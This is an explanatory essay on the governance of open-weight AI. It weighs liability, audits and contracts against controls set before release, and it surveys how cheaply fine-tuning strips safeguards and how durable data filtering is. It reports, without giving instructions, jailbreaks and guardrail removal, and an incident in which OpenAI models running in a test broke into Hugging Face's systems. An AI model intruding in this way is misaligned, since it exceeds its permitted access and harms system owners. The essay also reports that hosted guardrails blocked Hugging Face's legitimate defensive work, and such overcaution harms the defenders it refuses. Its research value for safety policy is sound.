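# Released AI models: can reporting, audits and contracts replace controls set before release?

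## How release changes what a provider can control

A modern AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that its developer adjusts during training. The upstream provider is the organisation that trains a model and decides whether and how to release it. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model through an app or a programming interface (a hosted model). It can deliver the weights to a named customer under a signed contract (a private transfer). Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download and run (an open-weight model).

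Whoever holds the weights can copy the model, change it and run it where the provider cannot watch. Lawmakers, companies and researchers have therefore proposed measures that apply after release: licence and contract terms, audits, incident reports, and legal duties on the people who modify, host or use the model. It is not yet clear whether these measures can replace precautions taken before release. The question matters because, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out, a provider can release a hosted model's weights at any time, but nobody can take them back.

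### From the provider to the user

People who obtain a model's weights avoid the expense of training it, which for a leading model is hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). They can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data to fit it to a task. Fine-tuning takes far less data and computing power than the original training, and it produces a derivative model. Developers also make derivatives by merging two models, or by compressing one so that it runs on cheaper hardware. People often call models with published weights "open source", but this is usually wrong because most providers withhold the training data and code, and some attach a restrictive licence, as Meta does with its Llama models.

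Several other parties may stand between the provider and the person who types a question. A hosting platform such as Hugging Face stores the model files and lets people find and download them. A downstream developer fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a model that another organisation made. A deployer puts a model to use, modified or not, and the deployer's users may not know whose model they are using. Downstream developers range from individuals to large corporations. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) explain in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that they are needed because upstream providers rarely have the capacity or the sector knowledge to adapt a model to a field such as healthcare.

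The value chain for open foundation models is non-linear, according to a map of the parties that industry, academic and civil-society experts made at an April 2024 workshop for Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*. Steps run in parallel, repeat or drop out, and one company may fill several roles. A derivative can go back onto the platform, where a second developer modifies it again. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) adds that these stages often cross national borders, which makes it harder to settle who is accountable when something goes wrong.

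### Five powers

A provider that hosts its model can see how people use it, refuse a user, block an output, correct a fault, and withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists similar powers and concludes that the developer loses all of them over a copy once somebody has downloaded it. Private transfer leaves the provider with less control than hosting but more than public release.

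| Power | Hosted model | Private transfer | Public open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing use | Yes. Requests pass through the provider's servers | Only what the customer reports or the contract lets the provider inspect | No, beyond indirect signs such as download counts and derivatives that others publish |
| Refusing a user | Yes, as far as the provider can tell who the user is | Yes before delivery. Afterwards the customer decides who uses the model | No |
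| Blocking an output | Yes, with filters on the provider's servers | Only while the customer leaves the filters on | No. Users can leave filters out and train refusals away |
| Correcting a fault | Yes, for every user at once | Yes, if the customer installs the new version | Only for people who choose to update |
| Withdrawing the model | Yes, within hours | The provider can demand deletion but cannot see whether it happened | No. A platform can remove its listing, but existing copies remain |

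Everything in the hosted column follows from the model running on machines that the provider controls. When Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, it banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* contrasts that case with open-weight models, which people can run on their own hardware, where the company can't see what they do.

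OpenAI's own models differ in how far the company can correct them after release. In April 2025 it updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues note that it cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could publish a better version, but each person with the old one would decide whether to switch.

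These powers have limits even for a host, and some of the tools in the hosted column fail some of the time. Users find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what its safeguards should stop. Customers who fine-tune a hosted model through the provider's own interface can override its safety training. A host also sees the requests and answers, but not necessarily what the customer does with them.

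Private transfer gets much less attention in the literature, although *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) objects to treating release as a choice between open and closed. The nearest equivalent that Tse and colleagues discuss is controlled download for approved users. Under such an arrangement, the provider keeps its full power to choose customers, but the other four powers depend on the customer's promises to report, keep the filter running, install the patch and delete the files on request. A promise from a hospital or a bank may be quite reliable, but it does not give the provider direct control. If one employee leaks a copy, the private transfer becomes a public release.

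Some of the control a provider loses on release passes to other people. A company that downloads a model and serves it to customers has all five powers over its own service. Partnership on AI observes that a platform that also runs models for its visitors can monitor use much as the original provider could. Much of the case for licences, audits and legal duties is that they can get the people who now hold the controls to use them. They do little to influence someone who runs a copy alone and wants the controls off.

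### Nineteen days in June

A US government directive in June 2026 showed that a provider can withdraw a hosted model after release. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners working on cyber defence. Both models stayed on hosted services, so even the partners did not receive the weights. On June 12, Anthropic received a directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it was switching off both models for all customers.

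Anthropic could refuse a particular group of users only if it could identify them. It had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), so it had to withdraw access for everyone.

The government had acted on a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. While the model was offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms on harmless coding work. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored both models on July 1, with Mythos 5 still restricted to approved organisations. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the system that has since developed around such decisions de facto licensing.

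Anthropic also ran the disputed task on other models. Kimi K2.7, from the series that the Chinese company Moonshot publishes with open weights, was among those that found the same vulnerabilities and wrote the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. No directive could have done to Kimi K2.7 what the June order did to Fable 5. A government might have pressed platforms to delist it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts delisting as a significant barrier to casual misuse. But motivated people would still have had their own copies or found one posted elsewhere. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still be of some use after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

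### Why anyone publishes weights

The June episode is also an argument for open weights. Customers lost a product for nineteen days under criteria that the government never published, which the Atlantic Council criticizes in *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. A customer with its own copy of the model can keep using it during a shutdown. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists both this stability and privacy among the benefits of running a model locally. For example, a hospital or law firm can use the model without sending its records to anyone else.

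Researchers benefit from release because some work on how models function internally requires direct access to the weights. Outsiders can also check a provider's safety claims more thoroughly when they hold the model. Local developers can fine-tune it for minority languages or specialised professional tasks that a large provider might never serve. Release can also increase competition, including on price. Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase run some of their services on Chinese open-weight models that cost 60 to 90% less than the American alternatives, according to SAN's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack*.

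A recent incident illustrates the argument that open models help defenders. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. It tried to analyse the attack with leading American hosted models, but their guardrails blocked the work as though Hugging Face were the attacker. It then turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and contained the breach. (OpenAI later traced the intrusion to two of its own models, which it had been running in an internal test.) More than 70 companies signed a letter that month arguing that open models strengthen defenders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed their claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely. One incident cannot settle that disagreement, but it does show that a host sometimes blocks outputs that defenders need.

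The benefits of open weights and the provider's loss of control have a common source. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) repeats a well-known list of how open-weight models differ from others: broader access, easier customisation, the ability to run and adapt the model locally, and the provider's inability to rescind access or monitor use. For example, a hospital that runs an open-weight model locally to keep patient records from the provider also prevents the provider from seeing how the model is used.

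### Before release and after it

An ex-ante control is a measure that a provider or regulator sets before release, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data, testing the model for safety, opening access in stages, or deciding not to release at all. Ex-post mechanisms, mainly incident reports, audits, contract enforcement and liability claims, act on use or harm after release. An ex-post mechanism can replace an ex-ante control only if doing so does not increase expected harm.

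Providers prepare some measures before release that take effect afterwards. A licence clause that forbids fraud doesn't change the model file. It has an effect when someone notices a breach and enforces the clause, or when a downstream developer complies because it expects enforcement. A fingerprint is an identifying mark that the provider embeds in the model before release, and it becomes useful when an investigator wants to link a derivative to its source. Partnership on AI classifies both measures as prevention, but they belong with the ex-post mechanisms if the test is when a measure can first change what happens.

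Account bans on a hosted model are ex-post controls because they act after release, but they are possible only because the provider decided beforehand to keep the weights. Hosting is therefore an ex-ante control, and it gives the provider the five powers.

### Four cases

Four invented cases will test each mechanism. They differ in who changed the model, whether anyone meant harm, and whether an outsider could have noticed in time.

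In case A, a hospital adapts a model to suggest drug doses and runs it on its own servers. The model suggests wrong doses for some patients, and staff act on them. The error is unintended, and the hospital can be identified and contacted, has records of what happened and has good reason to prevent it from happening again. The upstream provider won't learn of the error unless the hospital reports it. That matters if the fault was in the original weights, because other hospitals may have built on the same model. If the hospital received the model by private transfer, rather than downloading an open-weight model, a contract could require it to report.

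In Case B, a start-up fine-tunes an open-weight model on harmless data, perhaps to answer customers' questions about furniture. The training weakens the model's safeguards, but the start-up checks only whether the answers about furniture are good before it publishes the result. Other people then download the fine-tuned model and assume that it refuses what the original refused. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, widely used datasets eroded safety training without malicious intent, so this accident is realistic.

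In case C, an anonymous uploader strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and shares the new version on a platform. Fraudsters download it and use it to write messages that cheat people out of their savings. Attribution means tracing a harm to a particular model and to the person who modified or used it. Here it has to succeed twice, because one party modified the model and another used it to commit fraud. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards.

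In case D, a group with money, expertise and its own hardware downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it in private and uses it to plan and carry out an attack that kills a great many people. How much the release contributed depends on its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. The group uploads nothing, has no customers and ignores the licence's restrictions. Outsiders may not learn that its copy exists until they investigate the attack.

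## When remedies after harm can replace prevention

The four cases raise the question of when it is enough to make people pay for the harm they cause, and when someone should stop them beforehand. Economists of law have studied this since the 1970s, mostly for factories, drugs and cars. Their answers need some adjusting for model weights, which can be downloaded, but they show what has to be true before anyone can safely drop a precaution and rely on a remedy.

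Economists mostly compare two tools, liability and safety regulation. Liability lets a court make whoever caused a harm compensate the victims. Under strict liability, the injurer pays whenever it causes an accident. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Safety regulation sets a standard of care that people must meet before they start. "Care" is any costly step that makes harm less likely, such as testing a model or having a pharmacist check the doses it suggests.

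### Shavell's four factors

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the Harvard legal economist Shavell (1983) identified four factors that decide whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer might avoid being sued, and what each approach costs to administer.

Shavell (1983) illustrates the first factor in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* with the example of an owner chopping down a tree that might hit a neighbour's garage. The owner can look at the tree and the garage, while a regulator knows nothing about either, so it makes sense to leave the decision to the owner and let the neighbour sue if the tree hits the garage. Regulators may know more when assessing the risk takes medical or ecological expertise.

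Regulators and private parties know different things about the risks of a released model. The hospital in case A (wrong drug doses) knows its patients and staff far better than any regulator. But it has no reason to test whether the same weights could help someone build a weapon, and probably couldn't do it well. Shavell extends his model to this kind of situation, where the regulator knows one part of the risk and private parties know the other. Regulation then does better than liability if the part only the regulator knows is much larger than private parties estimate.

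The next two factors weaken the threat of liability. An injurer with few assets can't pay for a large harm, and an injurer may never be sued if the harm is hard to trace, takes years to appear or is spread across so many victims that none finds a lawsuit worthwhile.

Liability costs less to administer than regulation because courts act only after a harm, while regulators also have to check people who would never have hurt anyone. In the extreme case, the threat of a lawsuit makes everyone careful enough to prevent all accidents, and the system costs nothing to run because nobody sues.

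### What a firm saves by taking care

Shavell expresses the two weaknesses of liability in one formula. A firm chooses how much to spend on care so as to make this total as small as possible:

**x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)**

Here x is the cost of care and p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care. The chance that a court holds the firm liable after an accident is q. The last term is the lesser of h, the harm, and y, the firm's assets, because the firm can't lose more than it has. Society's total cost is x + p(x) × h. The two totals match only if liability is certain and the firm can pay in full; otherwise the firm has too little reason to be careful.

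Suppose a precaution costs $2 million a year and halves a 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion harm. Cutting the probability by half a percentage point saves society an expected $5 million a year, so the precaution is worth buying. Now suppose the firm has $50 million in assets and a 20% chance of being held liable if the harm occurs. The precaution saves the firm an expected 0.5% of 20% of $50 million, or $50,000 a year. Even if liability were certain, it would save only $250,000, so a firm that cares only about money will not buy it.

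The table gives the same calculation for richer firms.

| Firm's assets | Yearly saving with a 20% chance of liability | Yearly saving with certain liability |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| $400 million | $400,000 | $2 million |
| $1 billion or more | $1 million | $5 million |

At a 20% chance of liability, the precaution saves even the richest firm only half of what it costs. If liability is certain, a firm needs $400 million to break even. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, object that economists have treated injurers who cannot pay and those who are never caught as one problem. The example supports separating them, because better detection does little if a firm has no money, nor does more money help much if nobody can find the firm. A court could multiply damages by five to offset a one-in-five chance of liability, but the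 firm with $50 million would behave exactly as before because it already stood to lose everything.

A negligence rule creates a stronger incentive because a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. If the $2 million precaution counts as proper care, it removes all of the firm's exposure instead of half. The firm with $50 million then saves $100,000 a year, or $500,000 if it is certain to be held liable whenever it has been careless. These savings are twice as large as before but still far too small to justify the precaution.

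### Firms that cannot pay

Lawyers call an injurer "judgment proof" if it can't pay what a court might order. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one. They may take too little care, and may also do things that nobody should do at all. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. A negligence rule helps with carelessness but doesn't discourage building the plant, because a utility that runs it carefully doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen. Similarly, a small company might publish a dangerous derivative model because it can't lose more than its own assets.

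Liability insurance could cover the gap, but people with few assets have little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover, 70% of the premium would cover losses that somebody else would otherwise bear. Governments can make insurance compulsory, as most US states do for car owners. This works well if insurers can see how careful a customer is and charge accordingly. If they cannot, Shavell finds that compulsory insurance may make people less careful, since they no longer risk their own money. An insurer can easily confirm that a utility has installed a safety device but may not be able to tell how well the utility trains its operators.

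Governments can also require a minimum level of assets. This excludes people who could pay for the harm they cause on average but not for the worst accident they might cause. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, raises a similar worry about compulsory insurance. The worry is serious for open-weight models because a rule that only insured or wealthy parties may download weights would exclude students and small developers, who are among the main beneficiaries of release. It would also require someone to check who is downloading, which is itself a control on access.

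Two other remedies in Shavell's 1986 paper are relevant to released models. Lawmakers can extend liability to a richer party connected with the injurer, as they do when they make employers pay for employees' mistakes. This reduces risk to the degree that the richer party has assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. Governments can also threaten prison, which may deter people who have no money to lose.

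### Substitutes and complements

A remedy is a substitute for a control set before release if it can replace that control without raising expected harm, and a complement if it reduces harm further while the control stays in place. Economists usually apply a looser test. They try to minimize the total of expected harm and the cost of precautions, so they would accept slightly more harm in return for a large saving on precautions.

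Shavell finds that, by the economists' test, it is often best to use liability and regulation together. In one numerical example, each party would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm in an accident. The regulator can't tell the parties apart, so it has to require everyone to spend the same amount on care. The best single amount is about $86, which is too much for the safer half and too little for the rest.

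If every party has $80,000 and a 90% chance of facing suit, liability alone works better than the $86 standard alone, and using both works better still. The regulator can then lower the standard to $70, which affects only the few parties who would cause less than about $13,000 of harm. Everyone else already spends more than $70 for fear of liability. If every party has $60,000 and a 50% chance of facing suit, the threat is too weak to make anyone spend more than the standard requires, so the regulator has to keep it at $86.

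So a strong enough remedy can replace part of a precaution. For example, a model's upstream provider might test less for medical errors, on the grounds that hospitals will test for them and be held responsible for the errors if they don't. This reasoning doesn't justify less testing for weapons risks.

Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, also favour combining liability with regulation in some conditions, but for a different reason. Earlier economists, among whom they cite Wittman (1977), had criticised liability because victims may not sue, injurers may go bankrupt and legal standards may be unclear. Kolstad et al. look only at the third problem. The firm they analyse doesn't know until after an accident how much care a court will demand.

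Uncertainty about how much care a court will require can lead a firm to spend too much on care or too little. Extra care reduces both the chance of an accident and the chance that the court will find the firm's care inadequate. If the firm knows roughly what the court will require, a little extra care makes liability much less likely, so it spends too much. If it has almost no idea, a little extra care hardly changes its chances in court, so it spends too little. A minimum standard set in advance helps when the firm would spend too little and makes matters worse when it would spend too much. Even where a standard helps, the regulator should usually set it below the ideal level of care, because fear of liability leads the firm to take some care beyond the minimum.

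The published version, Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), kept the main result, although Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment with the same title, showed that the argument needs one more mild premise. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson's example of great uncertainty was genetic engineering, then a new technology. Fine-tuning looks similarly uncertain today. The start-up in case B, which accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while training it to discuss furniture, would struggle to find out what tests a court would expect of it.

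Kolstad and colleagues also suggest using ex-ante rules alone when a lawsuit has no chance of succeeding. They think this might happen if a harm is so new that nobody is sure whom it affects or what it does, but people suspect it could be catastrophic.

### The case for waiting

There is a good case for relying mostly on ex-post rules. People find uses for a general-purpose model that nobody foresaw at release, and a regulator can't write sensible rules for uses it hasn't imagined. It can only restrict the model itself, which affects every user. If a provider filters toxicology out of the training data, it hinders a poisons clinic as much as a poisoner. This is an extreme form of Shavell's uniform standard. A court can treat the clinic and the poisoner differently because it looks at what each of them did.

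The harm from restricting models too much is also easy to overlook. When a model gives a patient the wrong dose, the victim can be identified and there may be a lawsuit, but nobody knows which patients were harmed because their hospital never got a model that would have caught a wrong dose. Hugging Face did notice when guardrails blocked its work on the July break-in, but it was handling an emergency and had another model to use.

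Actual harms also provide better information than forecasts do. Polisar's *From Individual to System Blame* describes negligence law as a way of learning from error. Courts expect people to anticipate only the dangers they could reasonably foresee. Once an accident has revealed a danger, anyone who repeats the mistake is liable, so everyone has a reason to find a safer method. A court hearing case A would have the dose, the patient's records and the model's output, while someone writing rules for medical models two years earlier would have had to guess all three.

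Ex-post rules may be cheaper too. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, a chapter in a 1994 National Academy of Engineering volume, argues that lawsuits deal with very unlikely events more effectively than regulation does, because writing and enforcing a regulation for each one takes a lot of time and money.

These arguments are convincing for case A and fairly convincing for case B, but much weaker for case D, in which a well-equipped group uses a model to kill a great many people. The same chapter favours regulation when the companies that cause injuries are too poor to pay, and almost no one could pay for a rare catastrophe. A catastrophe's rarity is a reason to save on paperwork, but it doesn't make the threat of liability more effective. In Shavell's formula, a low probability shrinks the firm's saving and society's saving by the same proportion. In the example above, the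 firm saves 1% of what society saves, and it would still save 1% if the accident were a thousand times less likely.

Learning from error also requires an error. That is acceptable only if people can live with the first one.

### Five premises

Anyone who proposes to drop a control before release and rely on remedies afterwards needs five things to be true:

1. Somebody notices the harm.
2. Investigators can trace it to a model and to the person who modified or used it.
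3. Someone within reach of the law or a contract can pay for the harm or act on it.
4. That action stops the harm from happening again.
5. Society can tolerate the first occurrence.

The first three conditions determine how strong the threat of liability is. If they held perfectly, most firms would be careful from the start and the last two would matter less. They never hold perfectly, so what happens after deterrence fails also matters. If one of the five conditions is false, a remedy can still usefully complement prevention.

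### Noticing the harm and tracing it

Case A does reasonably well here, though less well than it first appears. Patients in hospital are already ill, so a wrong dose can look like the disease getting worse. Shavell gives the similar example of a person's lung cancer, which might come from the workplace, medical X-rays or natural causes. But the hospital has a record of each suggestion and each patient's outcome, so it can compare outcomes before and after it began using the model. An outside investigator with access to the records could do the same.

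Tracing the error to the hospital is then easy, and that may be enough for compensation. Correcting the error takes more work, because somebody has to find out whether it came from the original weights or from the hospital's fine-tuning.

In case D everyone notices the attack, but they may not realize that a model helped. The police might well find the attackers by ordinary means, and a prosecutor can convict them of murder without knowing which model they used. But if nobody finds their computers, the provider may never learn that its release contributed, and it will have no new reason to be careful with its next release.

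Police catch some plotters before they act, because people planning attacks have to buy materials and talk to each other. That is a good reason not to treat every release of a capable model as a disaster, but it doesn't offset any added risk, because the police were already doing this before the release. If a model lets more groups attempt an attack, or lets them do it with fewer accomplices and fewer suspicious purchases, expected harm rises unless the police also get better at catching them.

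### Someone who can pay or act

The hospital in case A is close to Shavell's ideal defendant because it is easy to find and probably has enough assets and insurance to compensate the patients. Its insurer can easily check whether the hospital tested the model on past prescriptions before using it, but will find it harder to judge whether the nurses have learned to question the model's suggestions. A small clinic may have too little money to compensate patients, but a government that already licenses clinics could require them to carry insurance.

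The theory doesn't cover case D. Shavell and Kolstad et al. study accidents, in which the injurer would prefer that no harm occurred and weighs the cost of avoiding it, but the group in case D wants the harm. Damages won't deter people who expect to be dead or in hiding, and prison deters only people who think they might be imprisoned. A safety standard addressed to the group would fail for the same reason. In the textbook comparison, regulation and liability apply to the same party, but in case D the only precaution that doesn't depend on the attackers' cooperation is one that someone else takes earlier. The provider is an obvious candidate to take it.

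Probably the best argument for relying on liability in case D is that the provider has the money to pay for the harm and chose to publish the weights. This fits Shavell's account of extending liability to a richer party. But that party also has to be able to control the risk, and the provider can do so only before release. The threat of a lawsuit would lead it to test the model more thoroughly, filter the data or withhold the weights, so liability would work by producing controls set before release. That may still be a good policy, since the provider knows more about its model than a regulator does, but it would not be a reason to drop the controls.

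Even a large provider cannot pay more in damages than it is worth. If an attack did $500 billion of damage and the provider was worth $50 billion, liability would make it account for at most a tenth of the harm, even if it was certain to lose in court.

### Stopping a repeat

The hospital can switch the model off the same afternoon. But if the fault was in the original weights, other hospitals will go on making the same error until they hear about it and install a correction. The provider of an open-weight model has no list of the hospitals using it. A health regulator could circulate warnings about models through the systems medicine already has for drugs and devices. Those warnings would reach hospitals that know which model they are running, but not a hospital that bought dosing software from a vendor who never said which model it uses.

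If the police arrest the group in case D, they stop that group, but they don't remove the weights from anyone else's computer, and the attack will have shown other people that the method works. A government can still make the next attack harder by restricting a material, patching the software that the attackers exploited or stockpiling a treatment. These measures work no matter how many copies of the model exist. They are more promising against cyberattacks, where a patch may close the hole for everyone who installs it, than against biological attacks, where a treatment can take years to develop. Most of these defences would have been just as useful before the first attack, which is a reason to prepare them before a release.

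### The first occurrence

Societies keep using hospitals despite some medical errors and try to learn from them, but no court can compensate a patient who has died. D'Antoni and Tabbach (2019), in *The Complementary Role of Liability and Safety Regulation*, show that negligence liability on its own is inefficient when victims can receive only partial compensation, as with death or serious injury. The fit with case A is imperfect because they study people who can affect their own exposure to the danger, which hospital patients mostly can't. Still, the hospital could run the model on last year's prescriptions with little effort before using it on patients, and liability gives it a reason to run that test but doesn't replace it.

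The remedies for case A are therefore good enough that the upstream provider needn't anticipate every dosing error before it releases a model. The hospital can check for those errors and has reason to. Liability complements the precautions closest to the patient.

In case D, the first occurrence is already the catastrophe. Controls before release can fail too, and nobody demands zero risk from a dam or an airline, so remedies and controls should be compared by expected harm. A control that fails half the time still prevents half the attacks it was meant to stop. A remedy could replace it only by deterring or disrupting as many attacks, and the threat of being sued deters almost nobody in case D.

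A better objection is about marginal risk. If equally capable weights are already on thousands of computers, withholding one more model doesn't reduce expected harm, so dropping the control is harmless even if all five premises are false. This argument can be sound for a particular release, but it depends on someone measuring what the new model adds before the weights are published. It is also less reassuring for a series of releases, because ten models can each add only a little to the one before, and the tenth can still be far more dangerous than anything available before the first.

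## Controls applied before release

A mechanism that acts after release only has to work as well as the control it would replace, and some controls set before release achieve very little. A provider can build safeguards into the weights so that every copy has them, but people can usually remove these safeguards cheaply. Deciding whether, when and to whom to release the weights is a much stronger control, though it prevents less harm once other providers have published equally capable models.

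### Refusals, and attempts to make them last

A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining on a vast collection of text. The provider then trains it to behave acceptably, which includes refusing to help with things like weapons or fraud. Refusal training changes how the model responds but leaves most of the knowledge in place, so a modest amount of further training can make that knowledge accessible again.

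According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025), people can remove an open-weight model's safeguards quickly and cheaply, sometimes in minutes. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the research director of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model without its guardrails how to make a dangerous virus. The model answered, but MacCarthy does not report whether the answer would have worked.

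Fine-tuning can undo a hosted model's safety training as cheaply as a released model's. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites researchers who undid an OpenAI model's safety training for less than 20 cents. But a host can screen the data that customers submit for fine-tuning, test the fine-tuned model and close the customer's account.

Some providers publish the model weights with a separate filter that screens requests and answers. Anyone can leave the filter out, but the UK AI Security Institute thinks such filters help against accidents and unsophisticated misuse. For example, the hospital in case A (wrong drug doses) has no reason to leave it out.

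Researchers have tried to make safeguards last through tamper-resistant training, which trains models against simulated attempts to remove the safeguards. Tamirisa and colleagues reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that their method was the first to withstand the attacks they tried. Qi, Wei and colleagues reported much less encouraging results in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (December 2024). According to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), Qi and Wei's group and a later one found that the method struggled against fine-tuning and made the model less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

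Developers chose the attacks used to test their own defences, which was part of the problem. A defence can withstand those attacks but fail as soon as someone changes the settings. Developers have often reported that their safeguards survive thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one small update to the weights. The best of these safeguards survive only several hundred steps when other researchers test them.

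*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tried to standardise tests of how well models resist tampering. It applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences, and tuned each attack to each model. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. Counting only attacks that lowered a model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth, every model's highest score for harmful compliance was above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models were fairly small, with at most 8 billion weights each, but nothing in the results suggests that the added defences would stop a determined attacker.

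Refusal training gives very little protection in case C, where an anonymous uploader removes it from a model and fraudsters use the result, so a substitute has very little to match. Refusals are more useful when people run the model as published, because someone who idly asks for something dangerous may well give up after being refused.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A provider can also remove text on a dangerous subject before pretraining, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. Their filter first flagged documents containing terms common in writing about biological threats. A small classifier could then select which flagged documents to remove. The two steps together used less than 1% of the computing power that training took. The strictest version skipped the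 classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

The team tested the models on fairly harmless biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did about as well as chance when they were not shown a list of possible answers. On unrelated subjects, they did as well as the unfiltered model.

The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text related to biological threats. The models still showed substantial resistance, more than ten times that of models with the best safeguards that developers add after pretraining.

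Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text gave the filtered models none of the missing knowledge, but it quickly wore away circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of harmful material. Filtering therefore helps in case B, in which a start-up accidentally weakens a model's safeguards while training it to discuss furniture. That training might still erode the model's refusals, but it won't restore the virology knowledge that was filtered out.

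Filtering fails, however, when someone supplies the missing information at the time of use. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about research papers, and the filtered models did well when given the passage that contained each answer. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

A model with a search tool could therefore look up much of what its provider filtered out. The team replies that a person could run the same search without the model. That is convincing for a single fact, but less so for technical papers that the person couldn't understand without help.

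Filtering removes specialised knowledge, which comes from a small share of the training text, but it does not reliably remove tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. The fraudsters in case C need a model that writes persuasive messages, and no provider can filter out persuasive writing. Casper and colleagues note that it is still unclear whether filtering can work for cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

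### How much durability is enough

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps isn't much in absolute terms. Anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing time for someone who already had suitable data.

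O'Brien's team thinks the data is the real obstacle. The harmless dataset and tests they used cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make, and making a dangerous one would require expertise that few people have. The team's view is plausible, but nobody has measured how good the data would have to be.

Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models, which biologists use to predict the properties of proteins, in sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predictions about viruses but hardly affected their other predictions. The team, which still had the removed proteins, then fine-tuned the models on them and recovered almost all the lost performance, at a cost of only about $80 even for the largest model.

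There is some evidence that filtering improves with scale. In the protein experiments it did more damage to larger models' abilities with viruses, and the model with 3 billion parameters took three to six times as much computing to restore as the one with 650 million. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found a similar trend in language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed medical text as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and cut individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model was as weak at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the factor was only about 30. (The hospital in case A could do nothing with such a model, which is a reminder that filtering removes a subject for everyone.)

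Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) found in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the measured advantage of the *Deep Ignorance* models could disappear under different test conditions. They limit this finding to their own runs and budget.

Partial filtering may achieve nothing. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025, it cut several biology datasets by about half. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with a similar OpenAI model trained without these cuts and found no real difference on biology.

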